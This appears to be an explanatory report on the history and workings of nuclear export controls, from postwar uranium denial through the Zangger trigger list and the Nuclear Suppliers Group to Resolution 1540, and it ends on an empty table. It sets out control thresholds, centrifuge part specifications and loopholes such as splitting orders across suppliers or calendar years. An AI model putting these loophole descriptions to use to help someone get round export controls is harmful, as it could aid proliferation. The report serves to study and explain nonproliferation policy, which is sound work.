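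The Soviet Union eased its uranium shortage with supplies from territory the Red Army had occupied. In 1945 a Soviet search team found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, about as much as Groves's minimum working stock. Yulii Khariton, a physicist on the team, later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had told him the find saved about a year. Larger supplies followed from mines in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. Groves mentioned neither country in his letter of December 1945, though Czech mines may have accounted for some of the missing 3 percent. By 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium to enrich it on an industrial scale.

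No contract could have kept this ore from the Soviet Union once its troops controlled the territory. The new mines were also poorly placed for a war in Europe, and Mellor notes that unrest in the client states made it more awkward to depend on them in the 1950s. Still, they supplied the Soviet project when it needed uranium most. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

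### Forecasts and the length of the delay

Gordin collected American forecasts of that date. Most were too late, some by more than a decade.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy |
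| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years, possibly after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) says the Soviet bomb arrived in half the time American intelligence had predicted. He gives 1953 as the consensus for the earliest probable date. The CIA did a little better with its earliest possible date, which was only about ten months late. Houghton blames the way the United States dismantled its wartime intelligence organisation, which left scattered analysts to guess at Soviet progress from the American and German experience.

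Knowledge of the ore may have made some forecasts worse. Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait for a Soviet bomb, and the Trust's hold on uranium was one of the most closely guarded secrets. In public, Groves gave other reasons for his forecast, chiefly the state of Soviet industry and his low opinion of Soviet engineers. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, including the shortage of uranium, but underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome them. Stalin could starve the civilian economy to pay for the project and strip factories from occupied Europe.

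Denying the Soviets uranium could have delayed their bomb even though it arrived sooner than predicted. Gordin writes that the monopoly "significantly hampered" the Soviet project, and Mellor says that lack of uranium stalled it in the first years after the war, "but not for long". Gordin does not estimate the delay, but if 100 tons saved a year, as Kurchatov remarked, the project was waiting for uranium, and an ample supply in 1945 might have brought the test forward by a year or more.

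It is harder to say how much the Trust contributed to that delay. Soviet deposits were poor and badly explored regardless of what Groves bought. His purchases mattered only to the extent that Belgium or another producer would otherwise have sold to Moscow, and in the early Cold War many producers might have refused anyway. High demand also encouraged prospecting, and it became clear that uranium was, in Gordin's words, "reasonably plentiful", which meant that no buyer could corner the market for long.

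### From ore to knowledge and equipment

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the American policy of denial a legal basis. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, banned private exports of fissionable material, and required the Commission's licence to export source material, a power that Groves's office had lacked in 1943. The Act also restricted information through a new legal category, restricted data, which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. American officials could not exchange information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

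Britain, the other partner in the Trust, was affected most by this. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records that Britain had agreed during the war that all the Trust's uranium should go to the United States for weapons, which left Britain with no reserve of its own. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". The British then decided to build plutonium reactors and asked the United States for the designs. Truman replied that he had meant cooperation only in basic science, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on ore, where they benefited, but much less on information.

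The talks collapsed in April 1946, months before the Act that is often blamed for this break became law. Arneson, who advised the State Department on atomic energy, wrote in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State* that one American worry was that Britain would be dangerously exposed in a future war. The Act made the refusal much harder to reverse, and Arneson later called the Act "the inhibiting factor" in what the United States could share.

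Britain had some leverage because it controlled half the ore. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new supplies equally, and uranium piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they agreed that the United States would get most of the uranium and Britain would run its stocks down to what it needed for current work, while the three partners would exchange information in nine areas. The British still found the Americans more restrictive than they had hoped, but they built their reactors and tested a bomb in October 1952.

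The United States was turning its attention to keeping equipment from the Soviet bloc. The American ambassador to Sweden met the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1947 and thought the Commission cared about Sweden mainly as a possible source of industrial equipment for the Soviet atomic programme. Matthews reported that Sweden cooperated promptly in two such cases, one involving ceramic kilns for Czechoslovakia and the other a guarantee that it would not re-export a type of vacuum pump. From 1948, Washington also barred countries that received Marshall Plan money from using American-financed goods to make strategic products for Eastern Europe.

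In 1949 the United States and its allies brought these controls together in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each enforced them through its own export licences. There were separate lists for weapons, dual-use industrial goods and atomic energy. The atomic energy list covered nuclear materials and the equipment for producing and using them. An exception for a listed item needed every member's consent, so a single government could block a sale.

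CoCom lasted until 1994. Its embargo applied only to communist countries, and a reactor sale to India or Argentina fell outside it.

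## How the Zangger trigger list works

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses under an international agency. His speech, known as Atoms for Peace, departed from the American policy of refusing nearly all foreign requests. Drawing on British archives, Stewart (2025) recounts in *Finally a functional regime* that the government then declassified information on atomic energy and exports gradually began.

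One of the first large transfers was CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied to India. It came without safeguards, partly because the two governments made the deal before the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Later suppliers could ask for international inspection, but no general rule required them to. When India sought a power reactor, the United States called the western suppliers together to agree on common terms. France insisted on deciding each sale separately, and the talks did not produce a coordinated system.

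If only one supplier demands inspections, it is likely to lose the order to a supplier that does not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, dealt with part of this problem by putting every supplier that joined under the same obligation.

### The phrase the treaty left undefined

In Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members promise not to provide two kinds of goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The first is source or special fissionable material, and the second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material.

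The IAEA's statute already defined source and special fissionable material, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared". A reactor vessel plainly qualifies, but a pump or a length of corrosion-resistant tube could go into either a reactor or a chemical plant. If a government read the phrase strictly, its exporters would lose sales to competitors in countries that read it loosely.

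Article III.2 matters most for buyers outside the treaty, because non-nuclear-weapon states inside it have already accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In a paper for the treaty's review conference, the Zangger Committee (2015) pointed out that states outside the treaty may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligations. The main examples are India, Pakistan and Israel, which count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty regardless of whether they have nuclear weapons.

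### Fifteen states in Vienna

From 1971 to 1974, 15 states met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. All supplied nuclear goods or expected to. Some belonged to the treaty and others planned to join. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they wanted to agree on what the undefined phrase covered and on the terms for exporting such goods, "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

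Accounts differ on when the members reached consensus. The committee dates it to 1972, while NTI gives 14 August 1974 as the date of the two memoranda that set it out. Most likely, the members settled the content in 1972 and their governments formally adopted it two years later.

British Foreign Office papers from 1973 show that the list existed but was not yet in use. The Soviet Union, which was not attending the meetings, gave the American mission its own list of items that should require safeguards, asked for clarifications of the committee's list and proposed additions. American and Soviet experts went through the technical points on 26 and 27 February and met again on 1 March, according to *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023). Another letter in the same file, *Pages 53-55 from FCO 551200* (2023), argued that suppliers should put the Zangger system into operation before trying to expand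 it.

On 22 August 1974 eight governments sent the agency's director general identical letters with the memoranda attached. They were Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. West Germany and the Netherlands, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, wrote separately that day, promising to follow the same memoranda but leaving out the other governments' reference to a commitment under Article III.2. The agency published the letters and memoranda on 3 September as Information Circular 209 (INFCIRC/209), *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). A month later the Soviet Union wrote again, pressing the European signatories to finish joining the treaty as quickly as possible.

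The trigger list's start date depends on whether one counts from agreement in 1972, adoption in August 1974 or publication that September.

### What is on the list

The current version of INFCIRC/209 is its sixth revision, the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). It still consists of two memoranda. Memorandum A covers nuclear material, as defined in the agency's statute. Memorandum B covers equipment and the non-nuclear materials that reactors need, and a long annex describes each item.

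Memorandum B has seven categories:

- nuclear reactors and their main parts, such as vessels, control rods, fuel cladding and coolant pumps
- non-nuclear materials for reactors, meaning heavy water, other forms of deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen) and very pure graphite
- plants and equipment for reprocessing used fuel
- plants and equipment for making reactor fuel
- plants and equipment for separating isotopes, which includes enrichment
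- plants and equipment for producing heavy water
- plants and equipment for converting uranium and plutonium into the chemical forms that fuel-making and enrichment require

The memoranda also set amounts below which a government can ignore the procedures. Most of these limits have not changed since 1974, but two are now much lower.

| Item | Limit in 1974 | Limit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Special fissionable material | 50 effective grams | 50 effective grams |
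| Natural uranium | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Depleted uranium | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Thorium | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Deuterium for reactors | 200 kg of deuterium atoms | 200 kg of deuterium atoms |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | 30 tonnes | 1 kg |
| Zirconium tubes for reactors | 500 kg | 10 kg |

The limits for nuclear material and deuterium apply per recipient country per year. The deuterium limit equals about a tonne of heavy water. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), the consolidated list, still set limits of 30 tonnes for graphite and 500 kilograms for zirconium.

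An effective gram is a way of weighting uranium by its usefulness for a weapon. A gram of plutonium counts as one effective gram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the limit works out as

50 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 62 grams of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or

50 ÷ 0.05² = 20,000 grams, which is 20 kilograms, of reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent.

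These amounts are small compared with the significant quantities that inspectors use. Fifty grams of plutonium is 1/160 of a significant quantity, and 500 kilograms of natural uranium is 1/20. Still, all the known wartime sales to the Soviet Union, about 430 kilograms, would have been below the uranium limit even if a single country had made them in a single year.

The 500-kilogram limit has two weaknesses. Each government counts only its own exports, so a buyer could in principle get just under 500 kilograms from each of twenty suppliers and obtain nearly a significant quantity in a year. The current text also counts exports by calendar year, rather than over any 12 months as the 1974 text did, which would allow one order in December and another in January.

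The list exempts gram quantities of nuclear material used as sensors in instruments. It also exempts, in any amount, plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238 and source material that the exporting government is satisfied will go only into non-nuclear products such as alloys or ceramics. The exemption for source material depends on the buyer telling the truth. In 1943 the Soviet Union said it wanted uranium to harden steel, and a licensing officer given that explanation today would still have to decide whether to believe it.

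### "Especially designed or prepared"

The treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" concerns what an item was made for, which is a narrower test than what it could do. Plenty of ordinary industrial equipment would work in a nuclear plant, but the list covers it only if someone designed or adapted it for that use. In the 2025 revision, for example, the committee deleted the entry for infrared analysers used in heavy water plants because they are not especially designed or prepared for making heavy water.

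Exporters and customs officers cannot always tell what an item was designed for, so the annex describes features that indicate its purpose. Some equipment has hardly any non-nuclear use, such as a remotely operated machine for chopping up radioactive fuel. Other items can be identified by their material. Natural zirconium contains hafnium, which absorbs neutrons and would interfere with a reactor. Removing the hafnium is expensive, and most other users of zirconium do not need it removed, so the annex describes reactor tubes as typically having less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium.

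According to the annex, the number of parts ordered can also be "an important indication of end use". Many of a centrifuge's stationary parts are easy to make from common materials, but an enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges.

The list is not meant to be complete. The Zangger Committee calls its entries "illustrative examples", and a government can apply the conditions to anything else it judges to fit the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared". But the committee has no mandate to go beyond that phrase. When France later suggested additions to nuclear export controls, a British official was unsure whether the items were dual-use, and pointed out that the committee's job was to decide what counted as especially designed or prepared (*Pages 216-222 from FCO 177-101* (2023)).

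### The three conditions

A government that wants to export a listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty must first obtain a promise that the buyer will not use the nuclear material for weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". If the export is equipment, the promise covers any material the buyer produces, processes or uses in the plant that receives the equipment.

The last few words of that condition closed off the argument, made by some governments, that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, for instance in mining or digging canals. India described its test of May 1974 that way. That October, the United States put its position on record in a letter to the agency. Its representative had told the agency's board in March 1972, and again in June 1974, that American supply agreements ruled out explosive devices of any kind, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received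 from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974).

The second condition is safeguards. The exporting government must be satisfied that an agreement between the buyer and the agency will cover the material or plant. For nuclear material, the agreement must apply from when the buyer takes responsibility for it, and no later than when the shipment arrives. The condition covers only what is exported, so a country can accept inspectors at a reactor it imports and keep them out of one it built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body founded in 1975, later set more extensive conditions.

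Under the third condition, the buyer may not pass the item on to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards too. Otherwise, a country that wanted to avoid inspection could buy the item through another country. This condition is also the main way the list affects buyers inside the treaty, who should use the list to decide what they can re-export.

The retransfer rule was awkward for the European Community, whose members were supposed to trade freely with one another. Denmark, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands told the agency in 1974 that they would apply it within the Community in light of their obligations under the Community's treaties. Memorandum A also has a retransfer rule for nuclear-weapon states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in 1974 meant France and China. Both joined in 1992, so no country now fits the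 description, but the rule is still in the text.

### One export from order to inspection

Suppose a power company in a country outside the treaty wants two tonnes of zirconium tubes to hold the uranium fuel in its reactor. It approaches a manufacturer in a Zangger Committee member country. The steps below apply only the committee's rules, not any further conditions the supplier's government may have agreed to elsewhere.

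The manufacturer looks up the tubes in its country's control list. They are designed as reactor fuel cladding and the order is far above 10 kilograms, so the manufacturer applies for an export licence. It tells the licensing office what the tubes are, which reactor they are for and who will operate it.

The office sees that the buyer's country is outside the treaty, so the three conditions apply. A power company cannot make promises on behalf of its state, so the buyer's government gives the supplier's government a written assurance. It promises not to use the fuel, or any plutonium that forms in it, for explosives, and to re-export the tubes only on the same terms. The supplier's government then checks that the buyer has a safeguards agreement with the agency that covers this reactor. If not, the buyer has to negotiate one or go without the tubes.

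Once the licence is issued, the manufacturer can ship. The supplier's government records the sale in its annual return, a confidential report on exports and licences to countries outside the treaty. Committee members exchange these returns each April. The government may also report the export to the agency. Schmidt (2005) explains in *Closing the Gaps* that such reports became routine under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. The protocol's list of reportable equipment comes from the trigger list.

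Once a zirconium tube is sold, inspectors count and monitor the fuel that goes into it like any other safeguarded material. They are mainly interested in the fuel because an empty tube cannot explode. People call this a trigger list because selling the tube triggers inspections of uranium and plutonium.

Now suppose a laboratory in the same country orders 400 kilograms of natural uranium from a supplier that has sold the country none that year. The order is below the 500-kilogram limit, so the supplier's government can disregard the procedures, though its own law may still require a licence and it can still insist on safeguards. If the laboratory orders another 150 kilograms in September, the total for the year reaches 550 kilograms and the exemption no longer applies. The count restarts from zero in January, so the same 150-kilogram order would be exempt if the laboratory waited until then.

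Dual-use goods do not go through this process. Schmidt, who chaired the committee from 1993 to 2005, noted that governments do not exchange assurances about them. The buyer's government usually states only that re-exporting the item would require a licence, and takes no further responsibility. The agency could not normally confirm that the goods had arrived or find out where they were. Schmidt concluded that routine reports on dual-use sales might burden the agency more than they helped it, though they could be valuable when inspectors already had doubts about a particular country.

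### How an informal committee binds its members

The Zangger Committee has no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. It hardly has an office, with its chair working at the Danish mission in Vienna and its secretary at the British one. Members decide by consensus, and their decisions are not legally binding.

The treaty's obligation is binding, however, and the committee only interprets it. Each government declares to the others that it accepts the interpretation, informs the agency and applies the interpretation through its own export law. A manufacturer that ships listed equipment without a licence breaks its own country's law and can be prosecuted there. If a government licenses a sale that the others think it should have refused, they can complain, but the committee has no procedure for overruling it. Every government has also reserved the right to interpret the procedures for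 itself and to control more than the list requires. The United States used this right from the start, telling the agency in August 1974 that it already required safeguards on additional items.

This arrangement let countries take part before they had ratified the treaty, and it let members revise the list without reopening the treaty. The US State Department's International Information Programs said the committee's informality let it take the lead on some issues that would have been harder to settle in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The committee now has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

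Because members decide by consensus, they can accept the list more easily, but they also find it harder to change. In 2000 some members wanted to add equipment for separating plutonium isotopes but failed to get agreement, and the list did not cover such equipment until 2008. In 2003 the United States alone held up the admission of Belarus, which joined in 2011. Stewart reports that people described the original list as the lowest common denominator.

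The link to the treaty also kept out France, a major exporter. France had refused to join the treaty, so it would not join a committee whose purpose was to interpret it. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British after India's test that "it might have been wiser" to write the committee's conclusions in broader terms, without tying them to the treaty. That might have brought France in earlier. But the treaty gave the list its legal basis, and without it a government could more easily have abandoned the export rules when a large order was at stake.

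The IAEA's index of the circulars, *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material*, shows how slowly members' separate declarations could come in. In January and February 1984, fifteen governments notified the agency of a change to the centrifuge entry. Two more letters about the change followed that August and September, and another in 1990. In 2007 the committee agreed on a simpler procedure, and the chair now writes one letter for all the members. Each government still has to put changes into its own law.

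### Keeping the list short

British officials worked to keep the original trigger list as short as possible. According to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991*, they aimed to identify the sensitive items. They favoured complete reactors and parts that were easy to recognise and essential to a reactor's operation. A short list is also easier to enforce, because officers who have to stop every pump and valve will spend most of their time on harmless shipments.

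In 1979, I. T. Manley of the Department of Energy wrote that the committee had discussed few items, had broadly agreed about them, and had finally excluded only two (*Pages 20-21 from FCO 96991*, 2023). The paper attached to his letter mentions primary coolant pumps, which circulate the fluid that carries heat out of the reactor core, and casks for shipping used fuel. Pumps were only partly excluded, because the list published in 1974 included those for liquid metal, a coolant with few uses outside certain advanced reactors. Pumps for water were added in 1994.

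Zirconium caused more trouble because Britain opposed listing the metal and its alloys, whose nuclear uses officials could not easily tell from other civil ones. The United States decided not to supply nuclear-grade zirconium to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. The question had practical importance in 1973, when India was building a power reactor near Madras and a British official asked colleagues to find out whether Britain had supplied any components for it. The list published the next year covered zirconium only as reactor tubes, in amounts over 500 kilograms. This met much of the British objection, since it is easier to identify the purpose of a finished tube than of a bar of metal.

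The rest of the 1974 list reflected the same caution. It left out reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. For reprocessing, it covered only the machine that chops up used fuel and the specially shaped tank for dissolving it. The current list has no exemption for small reactors, and its reprocessing section also covers solvent extractors, storage vessels and systems for measuring neutrons.

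Manley doubted that a formal review of the "grey areas", the items of uncertain status, would be useful. The committee had never discussed the goods that were causing concern by 1979, and he preferred to consider them by country and item. That approach let Britain respond to a suspicious order without waiting for a consensus in Vienna, but it did not stop the same customer from buying elsewhere.

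### How the centrifuge entry grew

The change in the list is easiest to follow in the entry for gas centrifuges. In a centrifuge, a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor spins at high speed in a vacuum with uranium gas inside it. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. In 1974 the committee covered all enrichment equipment in a single sentence, as "each of the major items" especially designed or prepared for separating uranium isotopes.

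That wording left exporters to decide what a major item was. A complete centrifuge surely qualified. But a country that meant to assemble its own would order bearings, end caps and motor parts from several companies, none of which looks like a major item by itself.

Zangger thought the lists were out of date. At a meeting in Berne, he suggested that the countries with centrifuge technology agree on a suitable list among themselves and then take it to the committee (*Page 32 from FCO 96_1386* (2023)). A British paper on the export policy of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, similarly recommended "pre-cooking" the change with interested countries and then persuading the other members to accept it without amendment (*Pages 34-35 from FCO 96_1386* (2023)). The committee already met regularly in Vienna, so a discussion there would attract less attention than a special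 meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Officials from some of these countries met confidentially in London, and Britain invited others, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, to further talks. *Pages 132-136 from FCO 151_47* (2023) describes a plan for each member of the committee to reinterpret the existing paragraph so that suppliers could stop exports of critical components. Members could do this because every government had kept the right to interpret the list for itself. Under this approach, a few countries with the relevant expertise had largely written the rule before the rest of the committee considered it.

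The detailed version appeared in February 1984 in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984). It ran to several pages and described the parts of a centrifuge by shape, size and strength. The committee has since widened many of the numerical ranges.

| Feature | 1974 | 1984 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor diameter | Not given | 75–400 mm | 75–650 mm |
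| Minimum strength of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, for rotors | Not given | 2.05 billion newtons per square metre | 1.95 billion newtons per square metre |
| Motor frequency | Not given | 600–2,000 hertz | 600 hertz or more |
| Motor power | Not given | 50–1,000 volt-amperes | 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Magnetic bearings | Not given | One type | Two types |

The numbers follow from the physics. The annex describes rotor walls that move at about 300 metres a second or more. A rotor 150 millimetres across has a circumference of about 0.47 metres, so at that speed it turns

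300 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 640 times a second.

A simple motor driving a centrifuge rotor at 640 revolutions per second needs current that alternates at 640 hertz, whereas mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60. The 1984 entry therefore also covered frequency changers, which convert mains current to the higher frequency, if they met its requirements for stability and efficiency. A licensing officer who knew nothing about enrichment could check an order against these figures.

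Precise figures also let a buyer see where the control stops. Under the 1984 text, someone could argue that a rotor 450 millimetres wide was not on the list. A government could still have refused the sale under its general discretion, but it would have had to defend a judgement instead of pointing to a number. The committee responded by moving the limits as centrifuges changed. It added valves for centrifuge plants in 2008, and the current list also names housings and the small tubes that draw gas out of the rotor. American officials have had the same difficulty with the performance thresholds for AI chips.

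Centrifuges can also separate stable isotopes, which are not radioactive and are used in medicine, industry and research. The current list applies the centrifuge controls to this equipment too, whatever the buyer says it is for. The committee usually focuses on purpose, but it makes an exception here because these machines differ so little from those that enrich uranium.

All of these entries describe finished or partly finished parts. The strong steel appears in the annex only as a way to recognise a rotor, and the list does not cover the metal itself or the machine tools that shape it. A country with skilled engineers could buy both and make its own rotors.

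## What the trigger list missed and how controls were widened

Between 1974 and 2004, four nuclear programmes got what they needed in ways the trigger list did not cover. India used a reactor that Canada had given it before the list existed, Pakistan ordered parts, and Iraq bought the machines that make parts. A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan then sold centrifuge equipment from countries with weak export laws. Governments responded to each case with new rules, sometimes years later.

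### India and the 1978 guidelines

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply as aid. The reactor used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their supplies for peaceful purposes, but no inspector checked what happened to the fuel. Indian engineers separated the plutonium in their own plant, by a chemical process that American scientists had described publicly in the 1950s.

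Canada broke no rule by supplying the reactor, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist in 1956 and India never joined it. India said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful. Canada had rejected that view before the test and suspended nuclear cooperation soon after it. The trigger list, which governments sent to the IAEA that August, would have required safeguards on a new reactor of this kind but did not apply to CIRUS. France, which could have sold India another reactor, did not belong to the Zangger Committee.

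In 1975 seven governments began meeting in London to agree on stricter terms. They were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. More joined over the next three years, and the "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's history, reprinted in CNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection by an American research centre, attributes the meetings to an explosion "by a non-nuclear-weapon State" but does not name India.

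The group published its guidelines in February 1978, almost four years after the test. It adopted much of the Zangger list but did not tie its rules to the treaty, so France could take part. The guidelines covered sales to all non-nuclear-weapon states, including treaty members. They also covered technology, so a buyer had to accept safeguards on certain plants it later built by copying an imported one. Suppliers promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and buyers had to protect nuclear material against theft.

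A dispute over heavy water shows why the separation from the treaty mattered. In 1977 the Zangger Committee updated its list to match the new guidelines, which included heavy water plants. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that these plants fell outside Article III.2 and that listing them would in effect amend the treaty, according to CNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2010* (2010). They still agreed to control the plants, as a commitment under the suppliers' guidelines.

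Like the Zangger conditions, the guidelines did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Several governments wanted that requirement, but France and West Germany resisted, and the group dropped the idea. The group then did not meet again until 1991.

### Pakistan and the parts of a centrifuge

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan had not joined the treaty, and a supplier that followed the Zangger rules could not have sold it an enrichment plant without safeguards. Pakistani buyers instead ordered components and materials separately from European companies, often using intermediaries and claiming an ordinary industrial purpose.

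The goods included steel tubes, vacuum valves and frequency inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with high-frequency current. Inverters also run textile machinery, and a British company sold a batch that was supposedly for a textile factory. Britain began requiring export licences for inverters after a member of Parliament asked about the sale in 1978, but one batch had already shipped. Dutch law did not require a licence for the steel tubes, so a Dutch manufacturer kept delivering them after its government objected.

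These sales were lawful because the 1974 list covered only major items of enrichment equipment, and an inverter or a valve did not obviously count as one. If the list had named them, the sellers' governments would have had to make safeguards at the Pakistani plant a condition of sale. Pakistan wanted the plant for weapons and would have refused, so the condition would have blocked the sales.

The detailed centrifuge entry, which included inverters (listed as "frequency changers"), appeared in February 1984. That was about six years after the British sale became public, and Pakistan was already enriching uranium. The Zangger Committee's official history does not mention Pakistan and attributes the change to a decade of technological development. Centrifuges had improved, but the inverters in the 1978 sale were ordinary enough to pass as textile equipment.

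Similar additions followed for reprocessing equipment in 1985 and gaseous diffusion equipment in 1990. Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. American plants had used the method since 1945, and Argentina announced in 1983 that it had mastered it.

### Iraq and the dual-use list

Iraq belonged to the treaty and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the 1980s Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. It worked on centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more tightly. The Manhattan Project had used electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States had largely stopped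 enriching uranium this way after the war.

Iraq bought machine tools, special metals, power supplies and vacuum equipment, and used them in its own factories to make enrichment machinery. Some foreign helpers broke the law, including German engineers who passed on centrifuge secrets, but many of the purchases were legal. A lathe that can shape a centrifuge rotor can also shape parts for a lorry, so it is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and the Zangger Committee had no mandate to list it. Export offices that did ask questions were usually dealing with a state in good standing under the treaty.

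After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme that summer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says in its history that "one state party to the NPT" had acquired uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to make items on the trigger list.

The group adopted a second set of guidelines in Warsaw in 1992, within about a year of the discovery. These cover dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. Unlike the trigger list, the dual-use list is definitive, with narrow technical descriptions of goods that members consider significant and controllable. Broad descriptions would make ordinary factory equipment subject to licensing all over the world.

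The group also tried to stop buyers who were refused in one country from buying in another. Suppose Germany refuses to license a furnace and notifies the other members. If the buyer then orders a similar furnace from an Italian company, Italy is expected to consult Germany before approving the sale. Italy can still approve it, because every government makes its own licensing decisions, but it will know why Germany refused.

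In Warsaw the members also made full-scope safeguards a condition for selling trigger-list items to any non-nuclear-weapon state. These safeguards require the buyer to accept inspection of all its current and future nuclear activities, not only of the imported reactor or material. The rule would not have stopped Iraq, which had already agreed to such safeguards, though it is often presented as a response to Iraq. It mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel. A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended the rule before the Iraqi programme was exposed, although the exposure probably made governments more willing to accept it.

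Two later changes bear more directly on what Iraq did. In 1994 the group adopted a "Non-Proliferation Principle", under which suppliers should refuse any sale they believe would contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer belongs to the treaty and meets all the formal conditions. From 1997 the IAEA gained stronger powers to look for undeclared activities. The Zangger Committee added electromagnetic separation equipment to its list in April 1994, in what it calls the largest expansion of the list's enrichment section up to that time.

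The Zangger Committee itself has not adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition. According to NTI, the committee's members agreed in 2000 to keep considering the idea. The committee's 2026 paper lists only the three original conditions.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Khan built Pakistan's enrichment programme from foreign parts, then began selling the same technology. His associates supplied Iran with centrifuge designs and components from about 1987. He later dealt with North Korea and with Libya, which ordered most of a complete centrifuge plant.

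The network spread the work for Libya over several countries. A Malaysian company made thousands of centrifuge parts, which went through Dubai. Its managers said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither had a comprehensive system for licensing such exports. The parts matched descriptions on the trigger list, but nobody in Malaysia had to check them against it. The Zangger conditions would have helped little, because they apply to buyers outside the treaty, and Libya and Iran were both members.

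When suppliers drew up the list in the 1970s, they could assume that few countries could make centrifuge parts. By the late 1990s, good machine tools were common enough that a manufacturer with no nuclear experience could make the parts from someone else's drawings. American and British intelligence had tracked parts of Khan's network for some years before October 2003, when a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya was diverted to Italy. Libya renounced its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

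The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It obliges every state to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on exports and end users. The suppliers' guidelines had bound only governments that chose to follow them. The resolution was only partly a response to Khan. President George W. Bush had called for such a measure in September 2003, before the ship was seized, and much of the concern was about terrorists.

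Resolution 1540 leaves each government to decide which controls are appropriate. A Security Council committee reviews what states report, but it does not inspect their customs offices. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added some pressure in 2005, when its members agreed to consider a buyer country's export controls before selling it nuclear material or equipment.

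| Programme | Supply began | Publicly exposed | Main new rule | Time from exposure to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
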